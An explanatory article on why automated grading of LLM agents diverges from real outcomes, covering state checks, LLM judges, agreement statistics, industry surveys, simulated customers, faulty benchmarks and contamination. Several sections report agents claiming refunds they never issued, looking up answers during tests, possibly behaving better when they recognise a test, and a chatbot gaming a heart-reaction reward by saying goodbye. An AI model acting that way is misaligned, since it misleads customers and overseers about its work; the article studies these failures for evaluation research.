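# Limitations of automated evaluation for LLM agents: mismatch with real outcomes, bias, unexplained scores and data leakage

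## How agents are graded automatically, and what practitioners distrust

An AI agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. For example, a customer-service agent looks up and changes bookings, and a coding agent edits files and runs tests. Automated evaluation uses software instead of people to grade this work. The software may be a fixed program that checks the result, or another language model instructed to read what the agent did and judge it. Companies use the grades during development, and many also use them as a release gate, putting a new version live only if its scores pass a threshold.

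In June 2026, the technology news outlet VentureBeat surveyed 157 people responsible for these systems, and only 5% said they fully trusted automated evaluation (*The agent evaluation gap*, 2026). The most common complaint was that the grades align poorly with real-world outcomes. The others were bias or inconsistency, a lack of explainability, and the leakage of private data during evaluation. How seriously to take each complaint depends a good deal on the kind of grader, and the differences are easiest to see in a single case.

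### One refund request, three graders

Suppose a customer with a basic economy ticket asks the airline's service agent for a refund three days after booking because a meeting was cancelled. The airline refunds this fare only within 24 hours of booking, or when the airline itself cancels the flight. The agent has this policy in its instructions, and it has tools to look up a booking, cancel it and pay a refund. The correct response is to refuse, explain why and leave the database unchanged.

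A run is one attempt at this task, from the customer's first message to the final state of the database. Its trajectory is the record of that attempt: the messages, the tool calls and their results, and any visible reasoning from the model. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's maker Anthropic, calls these a "trial" and a "transcript". The guide also distinguishes the record from the outcome, because an agent can end a conversation with "Your flight has been booked" when no reservation exists in the database. A grader is any automatic method that gives a run a score or a pass/fail verdict.

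The simplest grader is a state check: fixed code that compares the result of the run with a result that somebody wrote down beforehand. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a test of this sort for retail and airline agents, in which a second language model plays the customer. Later tests of service agents follow the same plan, which *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) breaks down into a set of tools, a database, a policy document and a collection of tasks. The score for a run in τ-bench is a product of two parts, each either 0 or 1:

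r = r_action × r_output

The first part is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires, such as a price the customer asked about. The code checks for this information by matching text. The run fails if either part is 0. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) uses the airline tasks from a successor, τ²-bench, and counts a run as a success only if the final database exactly matches the one that a reference run produced.

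In the refund case, the expected database is unchanged, so the state check fails only the agents that pay the refund. It passes an agent that tells the customer the money will arrive within a week but never issues the refund. This is a false pass, a passing verdict on a run that failed. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full score "might be a necessary but not sufficient condition" for success. They give the example of an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the policy but leaves the database in the expected state. A run can also succeed without a full score. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy on a τ²-bench flight-booking task, got the customer a better result than the expected one, and failed the test as written.

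An LLM judge is a language model prompted to read a run and return a verdict. Its prompt usually contains the trajectory and a rubric, which is a set of written grading criteria. For the refund request, a rubric might ask whether the agent looked up the booking before deciding, gave the correct reason, and avoided promising anything the policy rules out. A judge with that rubric can catch a false promise because the promise appears in the text, but it has no information beyond the text. Suppose the agent called the refund tool, received a time-out message, and then declined the request. If the payment went through despite the message, the database contains a refund that the policy forbids, while the trajectory ends in what looks like a correct refusal.

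An agent judge can use tools to gather more evidence before it gives a verdict. It could query the refunds table, check the time of booking or open the current version of the policy, so in principle it can combine the evidence of a state check with that of an LLM judge. This helps only when the judge makes the right query. The judge also needs access to the company's systems, and every lookup adds to the cost.

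| What the agent did | State check | LLM judge | Agent judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the booking, explained the rule, declined | Pass | Should pass | Should pass |
| Paid the refund | Fail | Should fail | Should fail |
| Promised a refund, never paid it | Pass (a false pass) | Should fail | Should fail |
| Called the refund tool, got a time-out, declined; the payment went through | Fail | May well pass | Should fail, if it queries the refunds |

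"Should" here means only that the judge has enough evidence to reach the right verdict, which a language model can still get wrong.

Most teams combine several types of grader. Anthropic's guide describes a test in which a support agent handles a permitted refund. A state check confirms that the ticket is closed and the refund is on record. Other code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100 and finished within ten turns. An LLM judge rates the agent's empathy, how clearly it explained itself and whether its answer was based on the policy text it had fetched. The team then decides whether a run must pass every grader or only reach a weighted total. Anthropic advises using code where possible, language models where necessary, and people sparingly, to validate the other graders. The makers of Bolt, an agent that builds apps, use a similar mix. They run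 static analysis on the code it produces, have browser agents try out the finished apps, and use LLM judges for questions such as whether it followed instructions.

### Why companies automate the grading

Anthropic's guide calls human graders the "gold standard" for quality but lists their drawbacks as expense, slowness and the need for experts. These drawbacks matter more because a handful of runs isn't enough to judge an agent, which can handle the same request differently each time. For example, an agent may refuse a forbidden refund one day and pay it the next, when the customer words the request differently.

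Yao and colleagues proposed a measure of this, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n, averaged over the tasks. For a single task with a fixed success rate, pass^k is that rate raised to the power k, so an agent that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds in three attempts in a row about 42% of the time. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt and on about 25% in all of eight attempts. If every task had the same 61% chance, the model would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. The model therefore succeeded almost every time on some tasks and rarely on others, which one attempt at each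 task could not have shown.

Running the same tasks many times multiplies the number of conversations a human grader would have to read. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* pairs 50 airline tasks with four customer personas, which makes 200 conversations of up to 100 turns for each version of the agent under test. Yao and colleagues ran each of their 115 retail tasks more than 40 times just to check whether the tasks were unambiguous. That produced over 4,600 conversations, which would take a person about 380 hours to read at five minutes each.

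Automated evaluation is also fast, so a company can rerun a test suite on every change to the agent's code. Anthropic says that when a new model comes out, teams with a suite can upgrade in days, while teams without one face weeks of testing. Anthropic sells both models and tools for evaluating them, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but the arithmetic above does not rely on it. In older documentation, Anthropic goes further and advises developers to prefer many questions with slightly lower-quality automated grading to a few graded by hand.

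That advice works for inconsistency but not for bias. An inconsistent grader gives different verdicts on the same run when the grading is repeated or something trivial changes. If those errors are random, they tend to cancel out over many runs. Bias is an error in the same direction each time, such as favoring longer answers, so averaging over more runs makes the score more precise without removing the error.

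A state check is very easy to run but takes a lot of work to write, because the task must have only one correct ending. If the script for the simulated customer leaves out the preferred payment method, the customer may choose a different card each time, and the final databases will differ even if the agent makes no mistake. Yao and colleagues wrote each script, ran an agent on it, read the trajectory and rewrote the script until they found no ambiguity left. They describe this as trading slow annotation for fast evaluation. This approach doesn't work for live conversations with real customers, because nobody has written down the expected database. For those conversations, and for tasks with several good answers, an LLM judge is often the only automatic grader available. Descript, which makes video-editing software, moved from grading its agent's work by hand to using LLM judges with criteria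 written by the product team, and it still occasionally checks the judges against people.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The usual way to test whether an automated judge can replace a human grader is to have both grade the same runs and calculate the percentage agreement, which is the share of runs where their verdicts match. This measure is easy to understand, but it can mislead when agents mostly succeed, because a judge that passes every run will still agree with the human most of the time.

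Say a person and an LLM judge each grade 100 runs of the refund task:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: pass** | 85 | 5 |
| **Person: fail** | 5 | 5 |

The judge and the person agree on 90 of the 100 runs, or 90%. But the person found ten failures, and the judge passed five of them. If the person's verdicts are correct, the judge missed half the failures. Automatically passing every run would also have produced 90% agreement with the person.

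Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each gave verdicts at random while keeping their own overall pass rate. Here both pass 90% of runs, so they would both pass a run 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, for a chance agreement of 82%. The observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. For the code that passes everything, chance agreement and observed agreement are both 90%, so kappa is 0.

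The same 90% agreement would indicate a better judge if the agent failed half the time. If the person and the judge both pass 45 of 100 runs, both fail another 45, and disagree on the other ten, with each failing five, chance agreement is only 50% and kappa is 0.8. The judge then misses five of the 50 failures. An agreement figure is therefore almost impossible to interpret without the failure rate. As a company's agent improves, its judge can get worse at finding failures while agreement stays the same.

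Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the errors. If all ten disagreements in the 100 runs are false passes, the judge and the person both pass 85 runs and both fail 5, and the judge passes ten that the person failed. Agreement is still 90%, and kappa rises slightly, to about 0.46, yet the judge has missed ten of the 15 failures. For a release gate, this matters more than the kappa. In the first version, the judge's errors offset each other, and its overall pass rate equals the person's, at 90%. In the second, the judge reports 95% where the person found 85%, so an agent could clear a 90% threshold that it should have missed. Finding out how many failures a judge will let through therefore requires counting the false passes directly.

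Both measures also treat the person's judgment as the standard. A person who read only the trajectory of the refund run with the time-out might agree perfectly with the judge that the agent had behaved well, even though the money was gone.

### What the surveys found

VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* reports a June 2026 survey in which 29% of respondents said poor alignment with real-world outcomes most reduces their trust in automated evaluation of agents. Another 21% chose bias or inconsistency, 18% lack of explainability, and 17% data leakage or privacy. Respondents worked at organisations with 100 or more employees, and 38% made the final decision on AI purchases. They generally buy and rely on evaluation tools. The survey measured their confidence in the graders, not how often the graders err.

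In the first complaint, the real outcome is what the company deployed the agent to achieve, such as a correctly settled customer request, and the score is a proxy for it. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*, a second VentureBeat article on the June data, gives examples of how the two can differ even when each step looks plausible on its own: an agent retrieves the correct account but updates the wrong field, or drafts a valid refund request but sends it without approval.

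"Data leakage" has two meanings in this field. In machine learning it commonly means that test answers have reached the model, which inflates its score. The complaint in the survey is about the exposure of private data. For example, the trajectory of a refund request may contain a name, a travel date and payment details, and a company shares all of these when it sends the trajectory to an outside model for grading.

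The order of the four complaints is uncertain. In a sample of 157, the gap between 18% and 17% is one or two people. The first complaint leads the second by about 13 people, which could happen by chance even in a properly random sample. The categories also overlap. A judge biased towards confident answers will also pass agents that go on to fail customers, and a respondent with that problem had to pick one label for it. The question asked for the limitation that matters most, so the 17% who chose data leakage are not the only ones who worry about it.

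VentureBeat repeated the survey in July and August. In July, with 108 respondents, trust in automated evaluation rose from 5% to 13%, or from about eight people to about 14, and the share who named poor alignment as their main concern fell from 29% to 19%, according to *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a briefing on the results by the consultancy Renascence. Responses shifted more in August, and in the opposite direction. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported for VentureBeat that 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents either let some agents change live systems after automated evaluation with no human review or were building towards it, down from 75% in July. Over the same month, the share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

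| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Allow unreviewed production changes, or are building towards them | 66%, apparently of all respondents | 75% of those that deploy agents | 56% of those that deploy agents |
| Had a customer-facing failure after a passed evaluation | 50%, apparently of all respondents | 49% of respondents | 61% of those that run evaluations |

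The second row shows a rise from June to July and then a fall in August. The rise may be an artefact, because June's 66% seems to include organisations without autonomous agents, which could hardly answer yes. In August, 27% of all 140 respondents already permitted such changes and another 20% were working towards them, 47% in total. On this wider basis, the share fell by about 19 points from June to August, the same as the fall from July to August when organisations without agents are excluded.

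The surveys don't show whether any company changed its mind, because each wave drew a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. Final decision-makers made up 44% of the July sample and 53% of the August one, but Plumb finds that willingness to do without human review fell within that group too, from 88% to 61%. That makes the larger share of decision-makers a less likely explanation for the fall. But reported use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% between the same two waves, which is very fast for corporate software to spread in a month. A different mix of companies is a more likely explanation for that jump than rapid adoption, and it could also account for part of the fall in willingness to do without human review.

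Findings that recur in all three samples deserve more confidence than changes between them. When asked which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, more respondents in each sample chose human review than automated evaluation pipelines (26% to 16% in June, 31% to 19% in July and 30% to 21% in August). In each sample, roughly half or more had also released an agent or other language-model feature within the past year that passed internal evaluation and then failed in front of a customer.

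Much of the difference between June's 50% and August's 61% for such failures may come from different denominators. VentureBeat's June article describes the 50% as half of those that run evaluations, but its breakdown adds up to 100% only if it includes the 8% who run none: 50% had a failure, 36% had not, and 6% did not track causes closely enough to know. Without the 8%, June's figure becomes about 54%. Both figures are shares of companies rather than rates of false passes, so a company that released fifty agents and had trouble with one counts the same as a company whose only agent failed.

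## Why passing a test may not mean working in practice

An agent can pass an evaluation and still fail customers, even if the grader applies its criteria perfectly. Before the agent runs, someone has to choose the tasks, simulate the customer and the company's systems, and define success. Any of these choices can make the score differ from the real outcome. The score can also mislead if the agent has seen the answers before or behaves differently when it recognises a test.

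### Test tasks and live requests

Test designers favour tasks that software can grade. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has acknowledged this about its own tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways these tests differ from real work. METR could use only tasks that software could score, which tend to be less open-ended and need fewer value judgments. None of the tasks involved other agents, and resource limits were lax.

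Coding tests show how much test tasks can differ from everyday work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood at the time, and passes if its change satisfies the tests that came with the developers' own fix. In the sample used in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the developers' fixes changed about 17 lines on average. The fixes in METR's *Research Update* (2025), which took its tasks from a study of developers at work, averaged more than 500 lines. Even in this study, METR kept only tasks for which the developers had written tests, and it warns that such tasks may be more clearly scoped than most.

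A company that writes its own test cases has a similar problem, because they cover only the situations somebody thought to include. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in describing how the Brazilian digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents. Even when every case is realistic, the score also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose an agent settles 95% of simple refund requests correctly and 60% of disputed ones. It will score 91.5% on a test with nine simple requests for every disputed one, but will settle only 77.5% of requests correctly in a week when half of them are disputed.

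### Simulated customers and tools

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer that τ-bench normally simulates, on all 165 tasks and with the same agent, and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly where a person would object. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

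How much the agent's success rate changed with simulated customers depended on which model played the customer. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and averaged the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. The gap was 9.6 points with GPT-4o as the customer and 17.2 points with the newer GPT-5.1. Groups of human customers differed from each other by 8.1 points, so GPT-4o matched the human results almost as closely as a second group of people would have, despite its unusual style.

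Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the same agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A test used to decide whether to release a new version of an agent often has to detect a smaller difference than this.

They also ran 18 of the tasks with people in place of the simulated customers. They chose three tasks at each of six simulated success rates, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time overall, but the gaps were larger at some levels. With people, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks at the 0% level and only 39.0% of the time on those at the 60% level. Part of the first gap is probably an artefact, because a task that fails in all five simulated runs might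 well succeed in a sixth. That doesn't explain the second gap, although a single unusual task could, since there were only three per level.

The average also hid a difference between groups. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that tests only with a simulator would be unlikely to notice this difference.

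The tools may be simulated as well. Nubank's simulator intercepts the agent's tool calls and returns invented results, so that no test run reissues a real card. Alcobaça and colleagues say that this leaves the underlying systems untested, including their delays and side effects. For example, a refund might go through despite a time-out message, but a simulated test would include that fault only if somebody had thought to program it.

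### Tests passed and code accepted

A test's success criterion is a proxy for what people want. Software development offers an unusually direct way to measure the difference, because the maintainers of open-source projects decide whether to merge each proposed change into the code. If a change passes the tests but no maintainer would merge it, it has met the criterion without achieving the outcome people wanted.

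In METR's 2025 study, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks and passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function. The staff estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, while the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task. On this rough estimate, the agent saved a good deal of work, but less than passing the tests would suggest.

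METR repeated the comparison in 2026 with project maintainers, who decide which changes to merge. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR treated that figure as the ceiling and divided the models' acceptance rates by it. After this adjustment, acceptance was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. The unadjusted gap was 34.9 points.

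The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With 47 fixes, the true figure could easily be from about 55% to 81%, which would make the adjusted gap roughly 16 to 30 points. So the gap is real, but its size is less certain than it appears from METR's figure.

Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of these faults. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. Newer models may do better.

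In customer service, the criterion can also miss what customers care about. Zhou and colleagues asked participants to rate each conversation on measures such as efficiency and whether they would use the agent again. They found that τ-bench's pass/fail score was largely unrelated to how people perceived the quality. The score is also the same for a completed request and a correct refusal, although a customer is unlikely to see these as the same result.

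### What the final state leaves out

A check on the final state scores two runs the same if they end in the same place. In the refund example, the database stays unchanged whether the agent checks the booking before declining or declines without looking anything up. If 70% of the refund requests in a test should be refused, an agent that refuses every request without checking any bookings scores 70% on them.

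Tests can miss skipped verification in the same way. For example, an agent might reissue bank cards to the address on file without asking whether the customer has moved. If the address is current, the final database is correct. If every test uses a current address, the agent always passes, and the problem first appears when a real customer's card is sent to their old address.

If an agent picks at random between two bookings, repeating the test will eventually expose a wrong choice and lower a measure such as pass^k. But an agent that always makes the same unchecked assumption will pass every repetition of any task in which the assumption holds. To catch it, the test needs cases where the assumption is false or a grader that examines the agent's steps. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank uses the second approach,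 with LLM judges that have separate criteria for whether the agent verified what the customer told it and whether it checked the delivery data.

### Faulty checks

Sometimes the criterion is reasonable but the code that implements it is wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks (about 82, or 16% of the full set). The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. One test called a new function by a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Another 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for features that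 the description didn't specify.

METR found far fewer such errors. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid change for only one problem. The two results are compatible because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. A maintainer may also reject a change that works but is badly written, and the failed test then doesn't count as an error.

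OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review in which humans made the final judgment flagged 200 of the 731 tasks, and a panel of engineers flagged 249. Zhou and colleagues note that a 2025 audit by Zhu and colleagues also found faults in the tasks and scoring of τ-bench, which isn't a coding test.

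Most of the errors OpenAI found make agents look worse than they are. Tests that check too little are more dangerous for a release gate, because they can let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review.

Leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score is odd if 30% of the tasks are broken, because a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must then pass at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests could explain some of those passes, and models may also have known some of the answers in advance.

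### Answers the agent has already met

Language models learn from huge amounts of public text, which can include test tasks and their solutions. In machine learning, this is called data leakage or contamination. It can inflate a model's score, making the score a poor guide to how the model will handle a new request.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description never clearly asked for, but the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model, GPT-5, to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the test over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, but OpenAI checked the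 strongest cases for this. The audit established that the models had been exposed to some of the material, but it did not measure how many points this added to their scores.

An agent with internet access can also look up answers during the test. In several runs of METR's 2025 study, the agent found the developers' own fix on GitHub, where the projects publish their code. METR excluded these runs after reading them. A company's private tests are less likely to have appeared in the agent's training data, but the agent may still be able to look up the answers. If a company turns old support tickets into test cases and the agent can search the ticket archive, it may find how an employee resolved the same request.

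### When the agent recognises a test

An agent that can distinguish a test from live work may behave better in the test. For example, it might follow a rule strictly when it expects somebody to check and loosely when it doesn't. Even if the test measured this behaviour accurately, the score would overstate how well the agent behaves with customers.

OpenAI's audit contains a small sign that models can recognize when they are being tested. While working on the task with the unexplained parameter, GPT-5.2 correctly predicted in its reasoning that "hidden tests will check new behavior." But the model might have written the same code for a real user, so this one remark can't show whether recognizing a test changes what an agent does. Measuring that would require giving an agent the same request with and without the signs of a test and comparing the results.

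Simulated tests contain signs that they are not real. Nubank had seven of its experts read 100 conversations, half real and half simulated, and judge which were real. They saw only the dialogue, and they correctly identified 42 of the 50 real conversations and 35 of the 50 simulated ones. Length may have helped them, since the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89% of real conversations, compared with 22% of simulated ones. A language model may be better or worse than people at spotting a simulation, but it has more information because it also receives the results of its tool calls.

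Running more tests doesn't solve the problem, because the agent would recognise those too. Comparing how it behaves in tests with how it behaves in a sample of live conversations would at least reveal any large difference.

### Tuning an agent to its score

Developers usually run a test more than once. Gupta and colleagues describe a loop in which the Nubank team traces each failure flagged by a judge to one part of the agent's prompt, rewrites that part and runs the evaluation again. This is a sensible way to remove faults, but it removes only those the judges look for, so over many rounds the score can improve more than the service does.

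Choosing the best of many versions has a similar effect, even if nobody rewrites anything. Each score combines true quality with error, and the error has probably raised the highest score. If the true differences between versions are about as large as the errors, roughly half of the top version's lead over the average will disappear in live use. Alcobaça and colleagues screened 29 configurations of an agent in simulation, so luck could have contributed substantially to the highest score.

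The effect is stronger when developers train a model directly on the score. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured this at Meta for a chatbot, which is simpler than an agent. They built a model to predict whether a user will react to a reply with a heart emoji, then trained versions of the chatbot to raise the predicted rate. When hearts had a small weight in training, real heart reactions rose by 9.7% in a live test, and the chatbot's helpfulness score fell by 4%. With three times the weight, hearts rose by 28% and the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

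The second version had also started to end conversations for no reason. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and users often leave a heart when they say goodbye. The offline score still correctly predicted whether hearts would rise or fall, but hearts had become a weaker sign of a useful reply. A company that monitored only hearts would have concluded that the aggressive version was its best.

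### Do offline scores predict live results?

A team deciding whether to release a change needs to know whether a change that raises the score will also make customers better off. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from Spotify, Schultzberg (2026) argues that the usual validation doesn't answer this, because a judge may agree with people about every reply while the changes that raise its score do nothing for customers. For example, the judge and human graders may both recognise that a new prompt makes an agent's explanations clearer, but this doesn't help customers who were calling back because their refunds arrived late.

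Direct evidence on whether offline scores predict real outcomes would be a record of past changes, showing how each affected the offline score and how it performed in an A/B test, in which randomly chosen customers get the new version and the rest keep the old one. Few companies have published such a record. Schultzberg says such comparisons have only begun for LLM judges, and cites the Nubank work of Gupta and colleagues. There are a few related results, such as *A/B Agent* (2026), which compares a language model's scores for proposed product strategies with the results when a company tried them.

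| Source | Offline score | Live measure | Compared across | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Failure rate according to LLM judges | Customer satisfaction, requests settled without a human | Versions of a support agent, V0 to V10 | "Strong", no coefficient given |
| Alcobaça and colleagues | Judges' scores on simulated conversations | Judges' scores on real conversations | 4 versions of a support agent | 0.74 (−0.77 to 0.99) |
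| Han and colleagues | Predicted heart reactions | Actual heart reactions | 10 versions of a chatbot | 0.95 (0.80 to 0.99) |
| *A/B Agent* | Language model's overall score | A/B test result | Product strategies | 0.67 |
| Schultzberg | Language model's rating of clarity | Clicks | 183 headline changes | About 0.15 |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals from a standard approximation that treats the versions as independent. With only four versions, the correlation of 0.74 is compatible with almost any true value. Both variables are judges' scores, so the correlation tests the simulated customers and not the judges.

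Only Gupta and colleagues compare judges' scores for an agent with customers' responses. The two versions with the largest drop in judged failures, about 20 to 25 points, also had the largest gain in customer satisfaction. That gain was 37 points on a scale that subtracts the share of unhappy customers from the share of enthusiastic ones. Another version improved only slightly on both measures.

This is encouraging, but these versions were easier to tell apart than those in most release decisions. The first could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to a person. Later ones could track a delivery and reissue a card, and almost any measure of quality would have shown the difference. Pooling such different changes can be misleading. Schultzberg constructs an example with two groups of changes where the score predicts nothing within either group, but the squared correlation is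 0.81 when the groups are pooled. Nubank also used the judges' scores to reject unpromising versions before they went live, so nobody knows how customers would have responded to them.

The A/B tests that Alcobaça and colleagues report have the same gap. An agent they developed with the help of simulation resolved 4.9 percentage points more sessions without a human than its predecessor (95% interval 4.1 to 5.7). A later change of model added another 8.8 points (8.0 to 9.7), with no clear change in satisfaction. These are real improvements for customers, but the team live-tests only candidates that pass the simulation, so the results can't show that this procedure selects better agents than a simpler method would.

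The choice of simulator matters. The one Nubank uses, whose maker employs two of the paper's authors, ranked the best and worst of the four versions correctly but swapped the middle two. A random ordering would come at least that close one time in six. A simpler simulator with the same information about the product ranked the best version last.

Headlines show the weakest correlation in the table. The language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, but the live measure was clicks, and a headline that withholds the point may well attract more. Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise doesn't explain the low correlation.

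In other cases, noise can make a useful score look useless. Schultzberg gives an example in which the true squared correlation is 0.6 but the observed one is 0.24, because the evaluation and the A/B tests both have sampling error. A company with small A/B tests could therefore abandon a good evaluation unless it corrects for this error.

### The case for narrow tests from live traffic

Defenders of automated evaluation can reply that most of these failures occur in broad, public, old tests. A company with one agent, one type of request and a steady supply of real conversations can build a test that has few of these problems. The tasks match live requests because they come from real conversations, the answers are too recent for a model to have learned, and the criteria can target faults that customers complain about.

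Nubank's experience is the best evidence for this. The team wrote five narrow criteria for its card-delivery agent. For each one, three analysts labeled between 90 and 888 examples from real conversations. The resulting automated judges were far from perfect, and the one that assessed whether the agent had checked the delivery data matched the analysts only 73% of the time. Yet the judges' average score correlated with customer satisfaction across the deployed versions. The bank then used the same method, with new criteria, for four other agents. In live tests, satisfaction rose for all five agents, and the share of requests settled without a human rose for four of them.

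Meta's result supports the same conclusion. The score that predicted hearts so well came from a model trained on reactions from live traffic, and its target was narrow and immediate. Han and colleagues warn that slower outcomes, such as whether people keep using the chatbot, are much harder to predict. This suggests that a test of a refund agent could predict whether a request gets settled today much better than whether the customer books again next year.

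The argument for refreshing the test regularly is plausible, but none of these studies compares a fresh test with a stale one. A related reason to keep checking is that Schultzberg's calculations assume the next change resembles past ones, and a switch to a new underlying model may not. When Nubank moved an agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up customer information before replying, because the new model followed instructions more literally and the instructions didn't mention the lookup. The team had to add an explicit rule.

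Even a good offline test may not replace most live experiments. Schultzberg gives a hypothetical example of a company with a support agent whose offline score explains 60% of the variation in live results, far more than in the headline data. If the company accepts at most a 10% risk that a change released on the score alone fails to help customers, it can skip the A/B test only when the score rises by at least 2.94 percentage points. About 14% of changes meet that threshold, another 6% score badly enough to drop without a live test, and the other 80% still need one.

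Once such a gate is running, the company also stops collecting the evidence that justified it, because it no longer runs A/B tests on the changes it approves by score. If high scores stop leading to better service, the remaining tests may not show it. Schultzberg proposes A/B testing a random sample of the approved changes anyway, though some customers then wait longer for an improvement the company was ready to release.

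## What a language-model judge misses in an agent's run

A company that grades live conversations usually has no expected result to compare them with, so it relies on an LLM judge. Judges agree with people on nearly every run in some studies, but do little better than a program that passes everything in others. Much of the difference seems to come from what information the judge receives and how precise its question is.

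### From trajectory to verdict

A judge has only the evidence that the evaluation software puts in its prompt. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested a typical judge on customer-service runs from τ²-bench. The prompt contained the simulated customer's instructions and reason for contact, followed by a transcript of the messages, tool calls and tool results. It omitted the company's policy and the expected result, as is common when judging live conversations.

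The software included only the first 600 characters of each tool result, and it removed the middle of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. Of the 120 runs Im examined most closely, 57 had transcripts over this limit. The judge returned a pass or a fail with a reason. Im asked for two verdicts on each run and passed the run if either was a pass.

Cuts like these can remove a fact that a decision depends on. In some of Im's runs, a second language model had to approve each change to the database, but it received only the first 800 characters of each message. One customer wanted to modify a pending order. The order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, so the checker never received it and rejected a legitimate change five times. The judge passed the run even though the order was never modified.

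The record of a phone agent's run is mostly screenshots, and the software has to choose which ones to show the judge. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that judges given 48 screenshots from across the run were 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points more accurate than judges given only the last one. But judges given 192 screenshots, shrunk to keep the total number of pixels the same, were 3 to 4 points less accurate than those given 48.

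The rubric determines what the judge looks for. Im's judge gave one verdict on the whole run. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, instead break each task into short statements, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and ask the judge about each one. They repeat each question, take the majority answer and score the agent by the share of statements it satisfied. The judge gets smaller questions, but somebody has to think of every statement that matters.

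### Typical errors

When an agent promises a refund but never pays it, a language-model judge can mistake the reassuring messages in the transcript for evidence of payment. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, describes a Microsoft system that avoids this error by grading the records an agent leaves instead of its messages.

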